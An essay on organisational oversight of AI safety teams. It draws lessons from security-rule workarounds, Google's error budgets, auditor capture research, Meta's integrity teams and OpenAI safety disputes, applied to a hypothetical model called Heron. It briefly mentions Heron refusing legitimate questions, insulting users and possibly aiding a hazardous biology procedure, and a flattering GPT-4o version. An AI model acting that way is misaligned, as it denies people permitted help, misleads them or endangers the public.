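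Economic theory predicts that the main advantage of opposed investigators is that they search harder for evidence. The experiments on dissent don't test this. Nemeth's dissenters didn't have to search, because the experimenters gave them their arguments. An opposition team at Heron's developer might find more by itself but hear less from others. That could be a good trade for a biology trial, which testers can run without much help from the engineers, but it would be a bad one for a problem that only the engineers know about, such as a late change to the training data. Workplace evidence from security teams is a better guide than these experiments to how often people withhold such information.

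## What happens when colleagues see safety staff as police

Information security teams protect a company's computers and data, largely by making rules that other employees have to follow. Researchers have been asking those employees since the 1990s how they deal with the rules, so the harm done by an adversarial stance is easier to see here than in AI companies. When a rule gets in their way, employees tend to quietly work around it or avoid the security team, so the team no longer knows what is going on.

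At Heron's developer, the testers might demand a five-day review of every change to the training data. Engineers with three weeks left could submit several changes as one, or call a change a bug fix to avoid the review. The testers would then see fewer changes and might conclude that the model was nearly finished.

### Why employees work around the rules

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how people use passwords at work. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the real share could be higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Another said that constant changes led people to choose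 passwords that anyone could guess. The company wanted frequent changes to limit the damage from a stolen password, but the changes made passwords easier to steal.

Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle in which security departments took this behaviour as proof that staff were careless, told them as little as possible and made the rules stricter. Stricter rules took more effort to follow, which gave people more reason to get around them. Having to dodge one rule also lowered people's respect for the others. Yet most staff cared about security when they could see a need for it. At the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people were very careful with their own passwords.

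Fifteen years later, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, found much the same at a large multinational. They analysed interviews with 118 employees in the US and UK. All of them knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many of the same people broke the rules when the rules got in the way of their work.

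| Obstacle | What employees did instead | Number who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable connection to the company network | Kept copies of files on their laptops | 12 |
| Long wait for access to a system | Used a colleague's account | 13 |
| Too many passwords | Wrote them down | 37 |
| Security software blocked their work | Used unapproved methods, such as renaming a file so that it got through | 43 |

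One person who joined a team didn't get access to its systems until about four months later, when he was about to leave. Until then, he used other people's logins.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these habits "shadow security" because employees who care about security invent their own substitute for a rule they think they can't follow. The substitute may be less secure than they realise. An employee without an encrypted memory stick copied files to an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, but an attacker who found the stick could have recovered the deleted files.

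The security team couldn't see most of this. Eight employees said the company ignored the concerns they reported. One had reported, without result, that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files. A security team that gets few complaints may assume its rules are working when people have only stopped complaining. Line managers knew more, but they often accepted the workarounds because they also cared most about getting the work done.

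We can't tell from these figures how common such behaviour is in other companies, or even in this one. The interviewees were among the first 120 people to answer an invitation in the company newsletter. People with a grievance may have been keener to volunteer, while others may have held back because the security chief had encouraged them to take part. But the pattern also appears outside offices. CPS-VO's *Science of Human Circumvention of Security* (2015) summarises interviews with and observations of hundreds of medical workers, who had dozens of ways around security rules that got in the way of looking after patients.

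Security departments often respond with more training, which may not address the problem. In interviews with German software developers for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), difficulties with processes and organisation came up 34 times, the complexity of security 32 times, and a lack of knowledge or staff five times.

### How security chiefs see their colleagues

Ashenden and Sasse (2013) interviewed five chief information security officers for *CISOs and Organisational Culture*. The officers worked in oil, banking, insurance, media and government, for organisations with a reputation for good practice. All five thought security was hard to sell to employees, who saw it as an extra task or an obstacle. It wasn't clear how the officers knew this, because they mostly sent messages out and heard little back. They tracked website visits or online quiz scores, and several admitted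 that these didn't show whether anyone behaved differently.

Only one officer described asking employees directly. That officer's survey found staff extremely confident that the company network protected them, while the IT department thought it "leaks like a sieve." The survey revealed a serious risk that more posters and quizzes would have missed.

The officers were also inconsistent in how they treated employees. They described them as sensible adults who would cooperate if they understood the problem, but also tempted them to briefings with pizza and video games. Ashenden and Sasse concluded that the officers lacked the standing to be heard, and suggested that some senior managers might prefer this. A separate security department satisfies regulators and lets the rest of the company treat security as someone else's job. For the same reason, Heron's product chief could welcome a safety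 team that acts like the police.

Ashenden and Sasse were looking for explanations rather than averages, and five interviews are too few to show how security chiefs in general think. But their account fits what employees said in the larger studies. *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* also cites research in which security professionals underestimated how much their systems interfered with other people's work.

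### Security staff inside product teams

A company can try to close this gap by putting a security expert in the product team. Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning*, studied one company that did this. A computer science PhD student worked there as a software engineer three days a week for eight months. The team had five software engineers, one of whom was trained in security and had the company's backing to push for safer methods. About two months before the student arrived, management had told the team to take security more seriously.

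Little changed in the first three months. Engineers sometimes knew how to fix a security problem and didn't, perhaps because they were short of time or customers wouldn't notice. Management also asked for an automatic scan for known flaws in code the team had borrowed. The scan found flaws and blocked engineers from adding new work to the product, but the team was able to switch it off by default and opened a ticket to deal with the flaws separately.

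Things improved once the security engineer and his colleagues worked through problems in their own code, where they could see how a general risk applied to their product. While reviewing a colleague's code, for example, he noticed that it might be misusing an encryption library. The team looked into it and found that the mistake could also have made the program run out of memory, a problem any engineer would want to fix. Even after more than 18 months on the team, he didn't always know the product well enough for his suggestions to work, and a reviewer from another department would presumably have known even less.

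This was a favourable case because the team made security products and had management's support. The observer was also trained in security and took part in the work, which may have contributed to the change.

Outside expertise had less effect on the software group studied in *Can Security Become a Routine?* (2017). Security consultants tested the group's product, reported its flaws and trained the group's members. The group understood security better afterwards but didn't change how it developed new features. It fixed the flaws in a separate stage meant for stabilising the product. Members agreed that something needed to change but defended the structure that hindered it. Responsible-AI staff face a similar problem when product teams consult them only at the end of a project.

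Some companies appoint "security champions", ordinary employees who promote the rules among their colleagues. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, argue that this works only if people can follow the rules. They analysed 608 survey responses from one large company and found that attitudes to security varied a lot, including between divisions. They recommend that companies also recruit champions who question the rules and can explain what is wrong with them. At Heron's developer, that could be an engineer who tells the testers that one of their checks wastes a day and suggests a faster one. The survey asked people how they would behave in hypothetical situations, so it doesn't show that such champions make a company safer.

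### Google's error budget

Google had a related quarrel between the developers who wanted to release new software and the operations staff who had to keep it running. Most failures follow a change, so operations staff had reason to resist changes. According to Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its approach to keeping services running, operations staff in this conflict usually add a check for every problem that has ever caused a failure. Developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates", or split a product up so that less of it needs a review.

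Google's answer was the error budget, an agreed amount of failure that a service may have before its developers must stop releasing new features and work on reliability. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set the service's reliability target, and a monitoring system measures whether the service meets it.

Suppose Heron's developer already sells an older model online and wants the service to be available 99.9% of the time. The service can then be down for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days, or 43.2 minutes.

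| Day | What happens | Minutes of failure | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A new release breaks the login page | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | A server fails | 6 | 25.2 |
| 19 | An update takes the service down | 30 | −4.8 |

The product team had planned to launch a new feature on day 22, but the launch now has to wait because another failure would put the company over its limit. The product managers chose that limit themselves, before anyone knew which launch it would delay. The reliability engineers don't need to show that the feature is dangerous, and it may be safe.

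*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives detailed rules for such a case. Only urgent repairs and security fixes can go ahead during the freeze. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation and at least one top-priority fix. Here, that rule applies to the failures on days 4 and 19. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. The policy also states that a freeze isn't a punishment.

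If the company always counts the last 30 days, the first failure drops out on day 34, which leaves 7.2 minutes of the budget free. Google Cloud (2018) suggests waiting until a fifth of the budget is free, about 8.6 minutes, so that a small failure doesn't immediately stop launches again. The second failure drops out on day 41, so the feature can launch then, 19 days late.

The budget also gives developers their own reason to ask for more testing when only a few minutes are left. Reliability engineers no longer aim for zero failures, so they have less reason to object to every change. If product managers find the freezes too disruptive, they can lower the target to 99.8%, which allows 86.4 minutes. They have to do this openly, but a company under pressure could still keep lowering the target until it never had to stop.

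Google says an error budget depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop launches, and it expects that some developers would accept a freeze only on management's orders. Companies may also apply the freeze rule loosely. In one example from Google Cloud, a single failure used 70% of a month's budget and, with other errors, took the service over its limit, but the policy didn't require a freeze if the engineers judged that kind of failure rare enough. This is Google's own account, and it doesn't compare services with error budgets to similar ones without them.

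### Which AI harms could have a budget

An error budget works for failures that are frequent, measurable, and tolerable to the company and its customers, such as a few minutes of downtime. It doesn't work for help with a biological weapon, which meets none of these conditions.

Suppose Heron had a 10% chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass killing. Nobody would accept that risk, yet there would be a 59% chance that nothing happened in the first five years and the budget looked untouched. Theo Klein, a Google engineer, said in the company's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that it is very hard to estimate a probability accurately without many samples. Measurement is also a problem because Heron's graders couldn't agree on whether a plan would work. If the company set the budget at zero, the rule would be no use until the first disaster, when it would be too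 late.

Google has run into this limit with its own products. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a fault that stops profile pictures from loading with one that shows a user's private contacts to another user, and says it would be appropriate to take the whole service down for the second. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) wrote that some of the company's products now have "error budgets of zero" for losses such as privacy breaches. Treynor Sloss founded Google's site reliability team, so he is not an opponent of the original idea.

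For those losses, Google looks for dangerous conditions before they cause harm. In 2021, software that automatically reduces the computing resources of Google's services received wrong figures about an important service. It scheduled a cut several weeks ahead so that people could object, but nobody got the notice, and the cut caused a major failure. Google could have fixed the problem at any time in those weeks if someone had been looking for it.

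Heron's developer could similarly count the hours in which its biology filter was off or had a known workaround. It might agree to stop launching new features whenever a known gap stayed open for more than a day. Testers could then cite this rule rather than having to win an argument. But the rule would cover only the gaps they had found. As Falzone and Treynor Sloss note, learning from past failures doesn't necessarily help people foresee something that has never happened.

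Some everyday harms fit an error budget better. Graders could read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with Heron each month, and the company might allow 20 in which the model insults someone and 100 in which it refuses a legitimate question. This rule could stop either team, so it would look less like policing. If insults went over the limit, the product team would stop launching features, and if refusals did, the safeguards team would stop adding filters until it had fixed its existing ones.

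The graders would need to be independent of both teams, and the company couldn't rely on users' ratings, since people gave good ratings to the flattering version of GPT-4o. Some harms, such as a model encouraging a suicidal user, are also too serious for the company to set a monthly allowance, even if it can measure how often they happen.

### The case for stricter enforcement

Defenders of policing can accept most of this evidence and still argue that people may dodge the rules because the company doesn't enforce them well enough. Most of the people in Adams and Sasse's study had never considered that the company might track what they did through their logins, so the threat of being caught can hardly have influenced them. The security scan that Tuladhar and colleagues describe did stop unsafe code until the team switched it off, which a stricter company wouldn't have allowed.

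The research also relies heavily on accounts from the people being policed, who have an obvious reason to blame the rules. None of these studies compares the number of security breaches at strict and lenient companies. Sasse co-wrote four of them, so they are less independent of one another than they may seem.

The evidence against relying on punishment is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite a review in which people's values and sense of what others expected predicted compliance better than rewards and punishments did. They also cite a focus group of professionals who thought disciplinary procedures and colleagues' behaviour both had a strong influence. Kirlappos and colleagues agree that punishments don't deter anyone if nobody enforces them, but they argue that heavy-handed enforcement increases tension, and that a company can't discipline everyone if most people break the rules. In Adams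 and Sasse's study, the only person who realised that the company could track him used other people's passwords for some transactions so that they would get the blame.

It helps to ask whether someone can follow the rule and still do their job. A new employee who has to wait four months for access can't, and harsher punishment would leave that person either idle or more careful about hiding the workaround. Locking a computer screen takes only a second, and one employee whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed had learned to do it because a teammate turned unlocked screens upside down. Heron's testers can reasonably insist on a ten-minute form that engineers skip. But if the engineers skip a five-day review with three weeks to go, the testers should first find out whether the review could be done in one day.

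Enforcement also works only for things the testers can check. They can refuse to sign if the model the company is about to release differs from the one they tested, but they can't easily catch an engineer who notices something strange in Heron's answers and keeps quiet for fear of getting into trouble. As in the experiments on labels, people who expect little cooperation offer less of it themselves. Under the Portsmouth shipyard's rule, workers can be punished for hiding a mistake but not for what a review of it finds. A similar rule would at least make it safer for that engineer to speak up.

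## What happens when safety staff grow close to the business

A tester who gets on well with Heron's engineers will hear about odd results that they would never mention to a tester they disliked, but may also find it harder to ask the engineers for a delay. Capture happens when people who check others' work drift towards the interests of those they check, and it doesn't require bribes or threats. The best experiments on capture come from accounting, where companies hire and pay the auditors who check their books. Among technology companies, Facebook is the best-documented case.

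### How capture happens

Capture can begin with a sensible decision. Heron's product chief invites the testers to planning meetings and gives them a share of the launch bonus, so that everyone has the same goal. The testers learn much more about the model, but they also start to think of the launch date as their own. The others notice when the most respected tester moves to product management with a raise.

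Testers without formal power also depend on the goodwill of product teams. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed one person who had joined a responsible-AI team and spent a lot of time looking for people who would let the team try its ideas on their products. A team in that position works on the products whose owners welcome it, and those may not be the most dangerous ones.

Next, the wording softens. The testers' first draft reads, "Heron gives novices significant help with a hazardous procedure." An engineer correctly points out that the graders disagreed, so the second draft reads "may give some help". After the product chief comments, this becomes "results were mixed and we will keep monitoring". Each edit is defensible, but the draft no longer contains "significant help", the phrase that triggers stronger protections.

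The testers also ask for less. In their first year they ask for ten changes and get four. By the third year they have learned which requests annoy people, so they ask for four and get three. The company now makes fewer changes, even though the testers' success rate has risen from 40% to 75%, which looks like growing influence.

Eventually the safety review becomes a box someone ticks on the launch form, and the company releases the model just as it would have without the review. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "decoupling", meaning that the company's policies and paperwork don't affect what it builds. They cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that privacy staff in technology companies end up serving the business of collecting data, partly because their work rewards documents and procedures over results.

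Safety staff can become more moderate without being captured by the business. A tester who drops a request after learning how the biology filter works may just be better informed. One way to tell the difference is to compare testers' past forecasts with what happened. If their predictions have become more favourable to launches without becoming more accurate, they have probably drifted towards the business's view.

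### Sincere bias and cowardice

One tester may think the biology result is dangerous but call it "mixed" out of cowardice. Another may sincerely believe it is mixed, biased by wanting the launch to go ahead. Protection from retaliation may help the first tester but not the second, who isn't hiding anything.

Psychologists who study conflicts of interest think it is very common for people to sincerely believe their own biased judgments. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how compromised they have become. According to *Conflict of Interest* (2004), self-interest influences people quickly and mostly without their awareness, while following professional duty takes deliberate thought.

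Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors at one of the four biggest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for a potential investor in it. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The effect is modest, and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ reliably. But the auditors had strong reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

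A second experiment separated what people said from what they believed. The researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh to act as the buyer and seller of an invented company and as an adviser to each. Each adviser also privately estimated the company's value for the researchers, and earned extra money if the estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. They missed out on money by being wrong, so they presumably believed their figures. When asked how far their role had moved their estimates, they gave answers that accounted for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

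Some of these advisers earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped for more work from the client. These incentives made no significant difference to their private estimates. In a third experiment, it didn't clearly matter whether advisers had chatted with their clients or never met them. Whose side people were on mattered more than money or friendliness, so stopping Heron's testers from eating lunch with the engineers may not help much. However, the experiments involved only a few dollars and a few minutes' conversation, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a career and a two-year friendship.

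Heron's testers don't represent the product team, so they should be less biased than these advisers. But safety staff often help write the report that a company publishes to justify a release. Testers who have spent a week explaining to the public why Heron is safe enough are poorly placed to judge the next unclear result.

### Auditors who expect to become managers

Internal auditors are the nearest equivalent to a safety team, since they work for the company they check. In *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (2011), Messier, Reynolds and colleagues report that more than half of the companies with internal auditors use the department as a training post for future managers. External auditors charged these companies higher fees. In an experiment, they also judged internal auditors in training posts to be less objective, though no less competent.

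That evidence concerns reputation. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to measuring behaviour. The researchers interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two chairs of audit committees, the board committees that oversee a company's accounts, then tested what they had heard against company records. Companies that moved their internal auditors into management had significantly worse financial reporting. The difference was smaller where the audit department had consistent leadership or the audit committee supervised it closely. Companies that use internal audit as training for management may differ from others in other ways, so the study can't show that the practice caused the worse reporting.

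*Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised* (Rose, Rose and Norman, 2013) reports an experiment in which internal auditors who expected a senior management job were more likely to support managers' aggressive way of counting revenue. *Can Using the Internal Audit Function as a Training Ground for Management* (Eller, 2014) describes an experiment that presented internal auditors with a hypothetical fraud worth either 1% or 30% of the company's profit. Auditors in a department that trained people for management were less likely to report the fraud, although they agreed just as strongly that reporting it was an auditor's duty.

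Eller takes this as a sign that people knew their duty but put their careers first, which would be cowardice. Two of the results don't fit that explanation well. The prospect of promotion didn't make auditors expect more personal harm from reporting a large fraud. Auditors with that prospect also saw the large fraud as no more urgent than the small one, which suggests their judgment was at least partly biased.

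Fear of the consequences can also be reasonable, and staff can learn it without being threatened, by seeing what happens to colleagues. *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) studied senior auditors who had formally declared that a client's financial controls were inadequate. Their firms were more likely to reassign them the next year, and gave them less prestigious clients who paid lower fees. CFO Dive reported that, in an earlier version of the research, fees across these auditors' clients grew 9% less.

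### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook, now Meta, used the word "integrity" for its work against false information, incitement, fake accounts and election interference. The company judged product changes largely by engagement, meaning how much people used the site and responded to one another's posts. Frances Haugen, a product manager on one of the integrity teams, left in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to journalists and the US authorities. She told the Senate that October that "the metrics make the decision" (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*).

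From 2018 Facebook's main measure was "meaningful social interactions", a score based on comments, reactions and shares. Integrity staff found that Facebook boosted posts it predicted people would reshare in long chains, and that this helped false stories spread. Facebook removed the boost for political and health posts. In April 2020 staff proposed going further, but according to an internal memo that the *Wall Street Journal* published, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wouldn't do so if it would materially lower the interactions score.

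Reducing harm didn't always make users less active. In September 2020 Facebook stopped counting the angry-face reaction when it ranked posts, three years after an employee had warned that favouring controversial posts could encourage abuse. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to documents the *Washington Post* reported on.

Changes also had to get past the public policy team, which dealt with governments and worried about accusations of political bias. In one case, which the *Journal* reported in 2020, integrity staff wanted to limit the reach of posts favoured by hyperactive users, who were often extreme partisans. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, objected that this could also hurt harmless enthusiasts. Zuckerberg approved the change at a fifth of its proposed strength and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again.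 Kaplan's objection was fair, but his team also had to stay on good terms with politicians who would have disliked the change. Google's AI Responsibility team now works in a division with duties similar to those of Kaplan's team.

Court records describe the same kind of decision at Instagram, which Meta also owns. According to a lawsuit by the Massachusetts attorney general, several senior staff wanted to ban camera filters that imitate cosmetic surgery because of the risk to teenage girls. Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, citing demand from users and a lack of evidence of harm. In a filing that became public in November 2025, other plaintiffs alleged that Meta's policy, legal and well-being teams had recommended making teenagers' accounts private by default in 2020. The growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result, and most teenagers didn't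 get the setting until 2024. Meta replied that the plaintiffs relied on cherry-picked quotations. Plaintiffs do pick the worst documents, so although these cases show how some proposals failed, they can't be used to estimate how often that happened.

Because they worked close to the business, the integrity staff had to argue in terms of engagement and ask for less. This closeness mostly didn't distort their judgement. They wrote bluntly about what they found, and the executives turned them down.

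Haugen testified that her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about. Even a basic detection system would have found many more cases, so understaffing discouraged the team from building one.

### The breakup of the civic integrity team and Meta's reply

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity unit and moved its roughly 300 people into a larger organisation under vice-president Guy Rosen, The Information reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Haugen said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest in keeping Facebook from being dangerous, according to KQED's *'Repeatedly Misled the Public'*. She also alleged that Facebook had switched off its election safeguards too soon, and that this contributed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

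Facebook answered that it had merged the unit with other teams so that more of the company could use its methods. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how the company had handled one set of measures. He wrote that Facebook had switched some of them off gradually as warning signs faded and kept many until the new president took office. Michigan Public (2021) quoted another executive, Neil Potts, as saying he "would categorically deny" that Facebook profits from promoting inflammatory posts.

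Rosen's point about the attack is sound, since the attack had many causes, but it is less relevant to whether the integrity staff lost influence. By 2022 about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, down from a core team of more than 300, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*.

The integrity teams achieved a great deal. An internal Facebook memo lists more than 150 covert influence operations removed since 2017 and more than 5 billion fake accounts removed in 2020, nearly all before anyone reported them. Between March and election day that year, the company took down 265,000 posts in the US for interfering with voting. These counts don't measure how much the teams missed. Most of the items also involve enforcing rules against people who broke them, which a growth team can accept more easily than changing what everyone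 sees. But Rosen confirmed in October 2021 that Facebook still wasn't boosting political posts based on how likely they were to be reshared, so the teams had changed the product itself at least once.

### Meta's automated risk review

Meta continued to remove specialist reviewers. In 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had looked for ethical problems in its products (Fortune, 2022).

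In May 2025 NPR, the American public radio network, obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for product updates. Until then, human reviewers had to approve updates after considering risks to privacy, to children and from harmful content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then check for itself that it had met them. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation.

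Software has one advantage here, because the prospect of a job in product management can't influence its decisions. It also applies the same rules the day before a launch as on any other day, and it could free experts from thousands of trivial reviews. But it depends on the product team's answers to a questionnaire, and a team can satisfy a form more easily than a person who can ask follow-up questions. Zvika Krieger, who used to run Meta's Responsible Innovation team, told NPR that self-assessments at the company had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

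Meta could find out how well this works by having specialists review a random sample of the automatic approvals. It told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, but it has published too little for outsiders to know the results.

### The case for staying close

Haugen's Senate testimony contains a good argument for keeping safety staff close to the business. She said that Facebook's growth teams were too separate from the teams working on harm, so new growth projects regularly undid hard-won integrity work. An independent office in another building would have learned of those projects even later. At Heron's developer, someone has to know that an engineer changed the training data last Tuesday, and an outsider probably won't know that.

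Research on internal auditors supports this. *Internal Audit Competency and Financial Reporting Quality* used LinkedIn career histories to show that companies with more experienced and better educated internal auditors had fewer errors in their accounts. According to *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, auditors need both competence and independence to improve financial reporting. By the same reasoning, a fully independent safety team would be no use if it couldn't understand Heron.

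Managers also listen more to people they expect to work with. In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 heads of internal audit and ran two experiments with executives. Managers relied more on recommendations from auditors who were on their way into management, mainly because they thought those auditors had more natural ability.

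That could outweigh some loss of objectivity. If Heron has ten real faults, a distant team might report eight and persuade the executives to fix three, while a friendly team might report six and get five fixed. The friendly team has done better, unless the biology problem is one of the four faults it didn't report. Capture makes that more likely, because people most want to explain away the findings that threaten a launch date.

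### Remedies that keep the knowledge

Regulators have often tried to prevent capture by limiting how long someone can check the same company. In the US, the partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, followed more than 3,300 clients of six large firms through 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audits didn't get worse over the five years, and there was little sign that a new partner brought a fresh look. The results suggested more benefit when several senior members of the team changed together, though that was also more disruptive. Five years may be short enough to prevent capture. But rotation also leads experienced auditors to put in less effort shortly before they have to leave, according to Niccum (2021), in *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections,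 study finds*.

A five-year limit would make no difference at OpenAI, where heads of Preparedness have tended to last months. AI companies have more reason to control where safety staff come from and go next than to limit how long they stay. The internal auditors' professional body bars new auditors from reviewing their old department's work for at least a year. The body also advises audit committees to look closely at how a rotating head of audit treats the department they came from and expect to rejoin, according to FM magazine's *Rotation model presents a challenge to internal audit independence*. Similarly, a tester who applies for a job on Heron's product team could keep working on safety but stop judging Heron.

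Someone outside the product team should also decide the testers' pay and promotions, as with a bank's risk staff. The evidence on giving that job to directors is mixed. Close supervision by the audit committee reduced the harm in Christ and colleagues' study, but auditors in Rose and colleagues' experiment became less objective when the committee had more power. *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 79 internal auditors. Those in management-training posts shaded their risk assessments towards managers' wishes when they reported to managers rather than to the audit committee. But their final recommendations were unexpectedly more favourable to the managers' plan when they reported to the committee. Changes in supervision also need checking in practice, because Boeing's certifiers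 got new supervisors but stayed exposed to the old ones. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) suggests that boards and regulators monitor what happens to the assignments of people who deliver bad news.

Separate pay won't remove sincere bias, since even the flat-fee advisers in Pittsburgh took their clients' side. Before the biology trial, Heron's testers could write down what result would justify a delay. A scientist from another team could then read the raw results without seeing the testers' draft or knowing the launch date. If the two conclusions differ, the executives should see both. Keeping the first draft with the final one would also let a director see that "significant help" had become "mixed".

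Written dissent mainly helps staff who have objections but are afraid to raise them. Since 1971, the US State Department has had a dissent channel through which diplomats can send objections to senior officials, who have to reply. At Heron's developer, a tester who disagreed with the launch could file a page with a testable prediction, such as how soon users would get around the filter. The product chief would have to answer in writing, and a director would read both pages six months later, which would be useful even if the dissenter turned out to be wrong.

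Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice-president whose job included responsible innovation, dissented in this way when Zuckerberg allowed the cosmetic-surgery filters. She wrote back that she would support his decision but wanted to record that she thought it was wrong, given the risks. Her objection didn't change the outcome, and it became public only because Massachusetts sued. Cases like that give company lawyers a reason to discourage employees from putting doubts in writing. After journalists began reporting on Haugen's documents, Facebook restricted which employees could read its internal discussions about integrity.

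## Trust, open disagreement and departures in AI companies

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling information. Like Facebook after Frances Haugen's disclosures, it had to choose between openness and control. Such disputes offer the most direct evidence on whether AI companies keep their commitments, tolerate disagreement, let bad news reach leadership and retain skilled staff. Nearly all of this evidence comes from former employees or from companies defending themselves.

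### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. Alignment researchers need a lot of computing power because many of their experiments involve training and testing models.

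Leike resigned in May 2024, within hours of Sutskever announcing that he was leaving. A few days later, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups.

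Altman answered that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a longer statement that there was "no proven playbook" for developing AGI and that they weighed feedback carefully. They didn't mention the 20% in that statement, which a forum reposted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

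The two promises differ. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips when it makes the first promise and 5,000 two years later. Under the first, it must give researchers 200 chips, by then only 4% of the total. Under the second, it must set aside 1,000, but it could use all of them to run its chatbot's filters and none for research on controlling future systems. OpenAI could then claim to have kept the second promise while breaking the first.

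A promise of computing power should be one of the easier commitments to check, because a company knows which teams use its chips. OpenAI published no figures with either statement, so outsiders have only the company's general assurances and the team's more specific account. If Heron's developer made a promise like this, it could name the team, state the amount for each quarter and show a director the usage records.

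Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, thought the problem went beyond chips. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### Exit agreements

For years, former OpenAI employees had a financial reason not to speak openly about the company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or reveal that they had made this promise. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

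Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then reported that company documents with his signature allowed it to. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

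These agreements weaken a defense people sometimes make of the companies, that most former employees haven't complained. Before May 2024, people who left OpenAI furious might have been as quiet as those who left contented.

### Disagreement before a dismissal

OpenAI has at times taken blunt criticism well. In 2020, Joshua Achiam told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing something was a terrible idea. Altman took him seriously and asked for his advice, Achiam (2023) recalled, but Achiam worried for a long time afterwards that he was in trouble. His worry shows that staff can be afraid of a boss who isn't angry with them. Achiam told this story while defending Altman in the week of Altman's removal and return, but it is a specific memory of a junior person objecting to a launch without being punished.

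In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president whose team wrote the rules for using its products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. She worried that it would harm some users and that OpenAI couldn't reliably keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false".

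Nobody outside the company can tell who is right, and the order of events doesn't help much. A head of policy opposes some part of a product almost every month, so a dismissal will follow a recent disagreement whether the reasons for it are good or bad. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI treated other executives accused of the same thing the same way.

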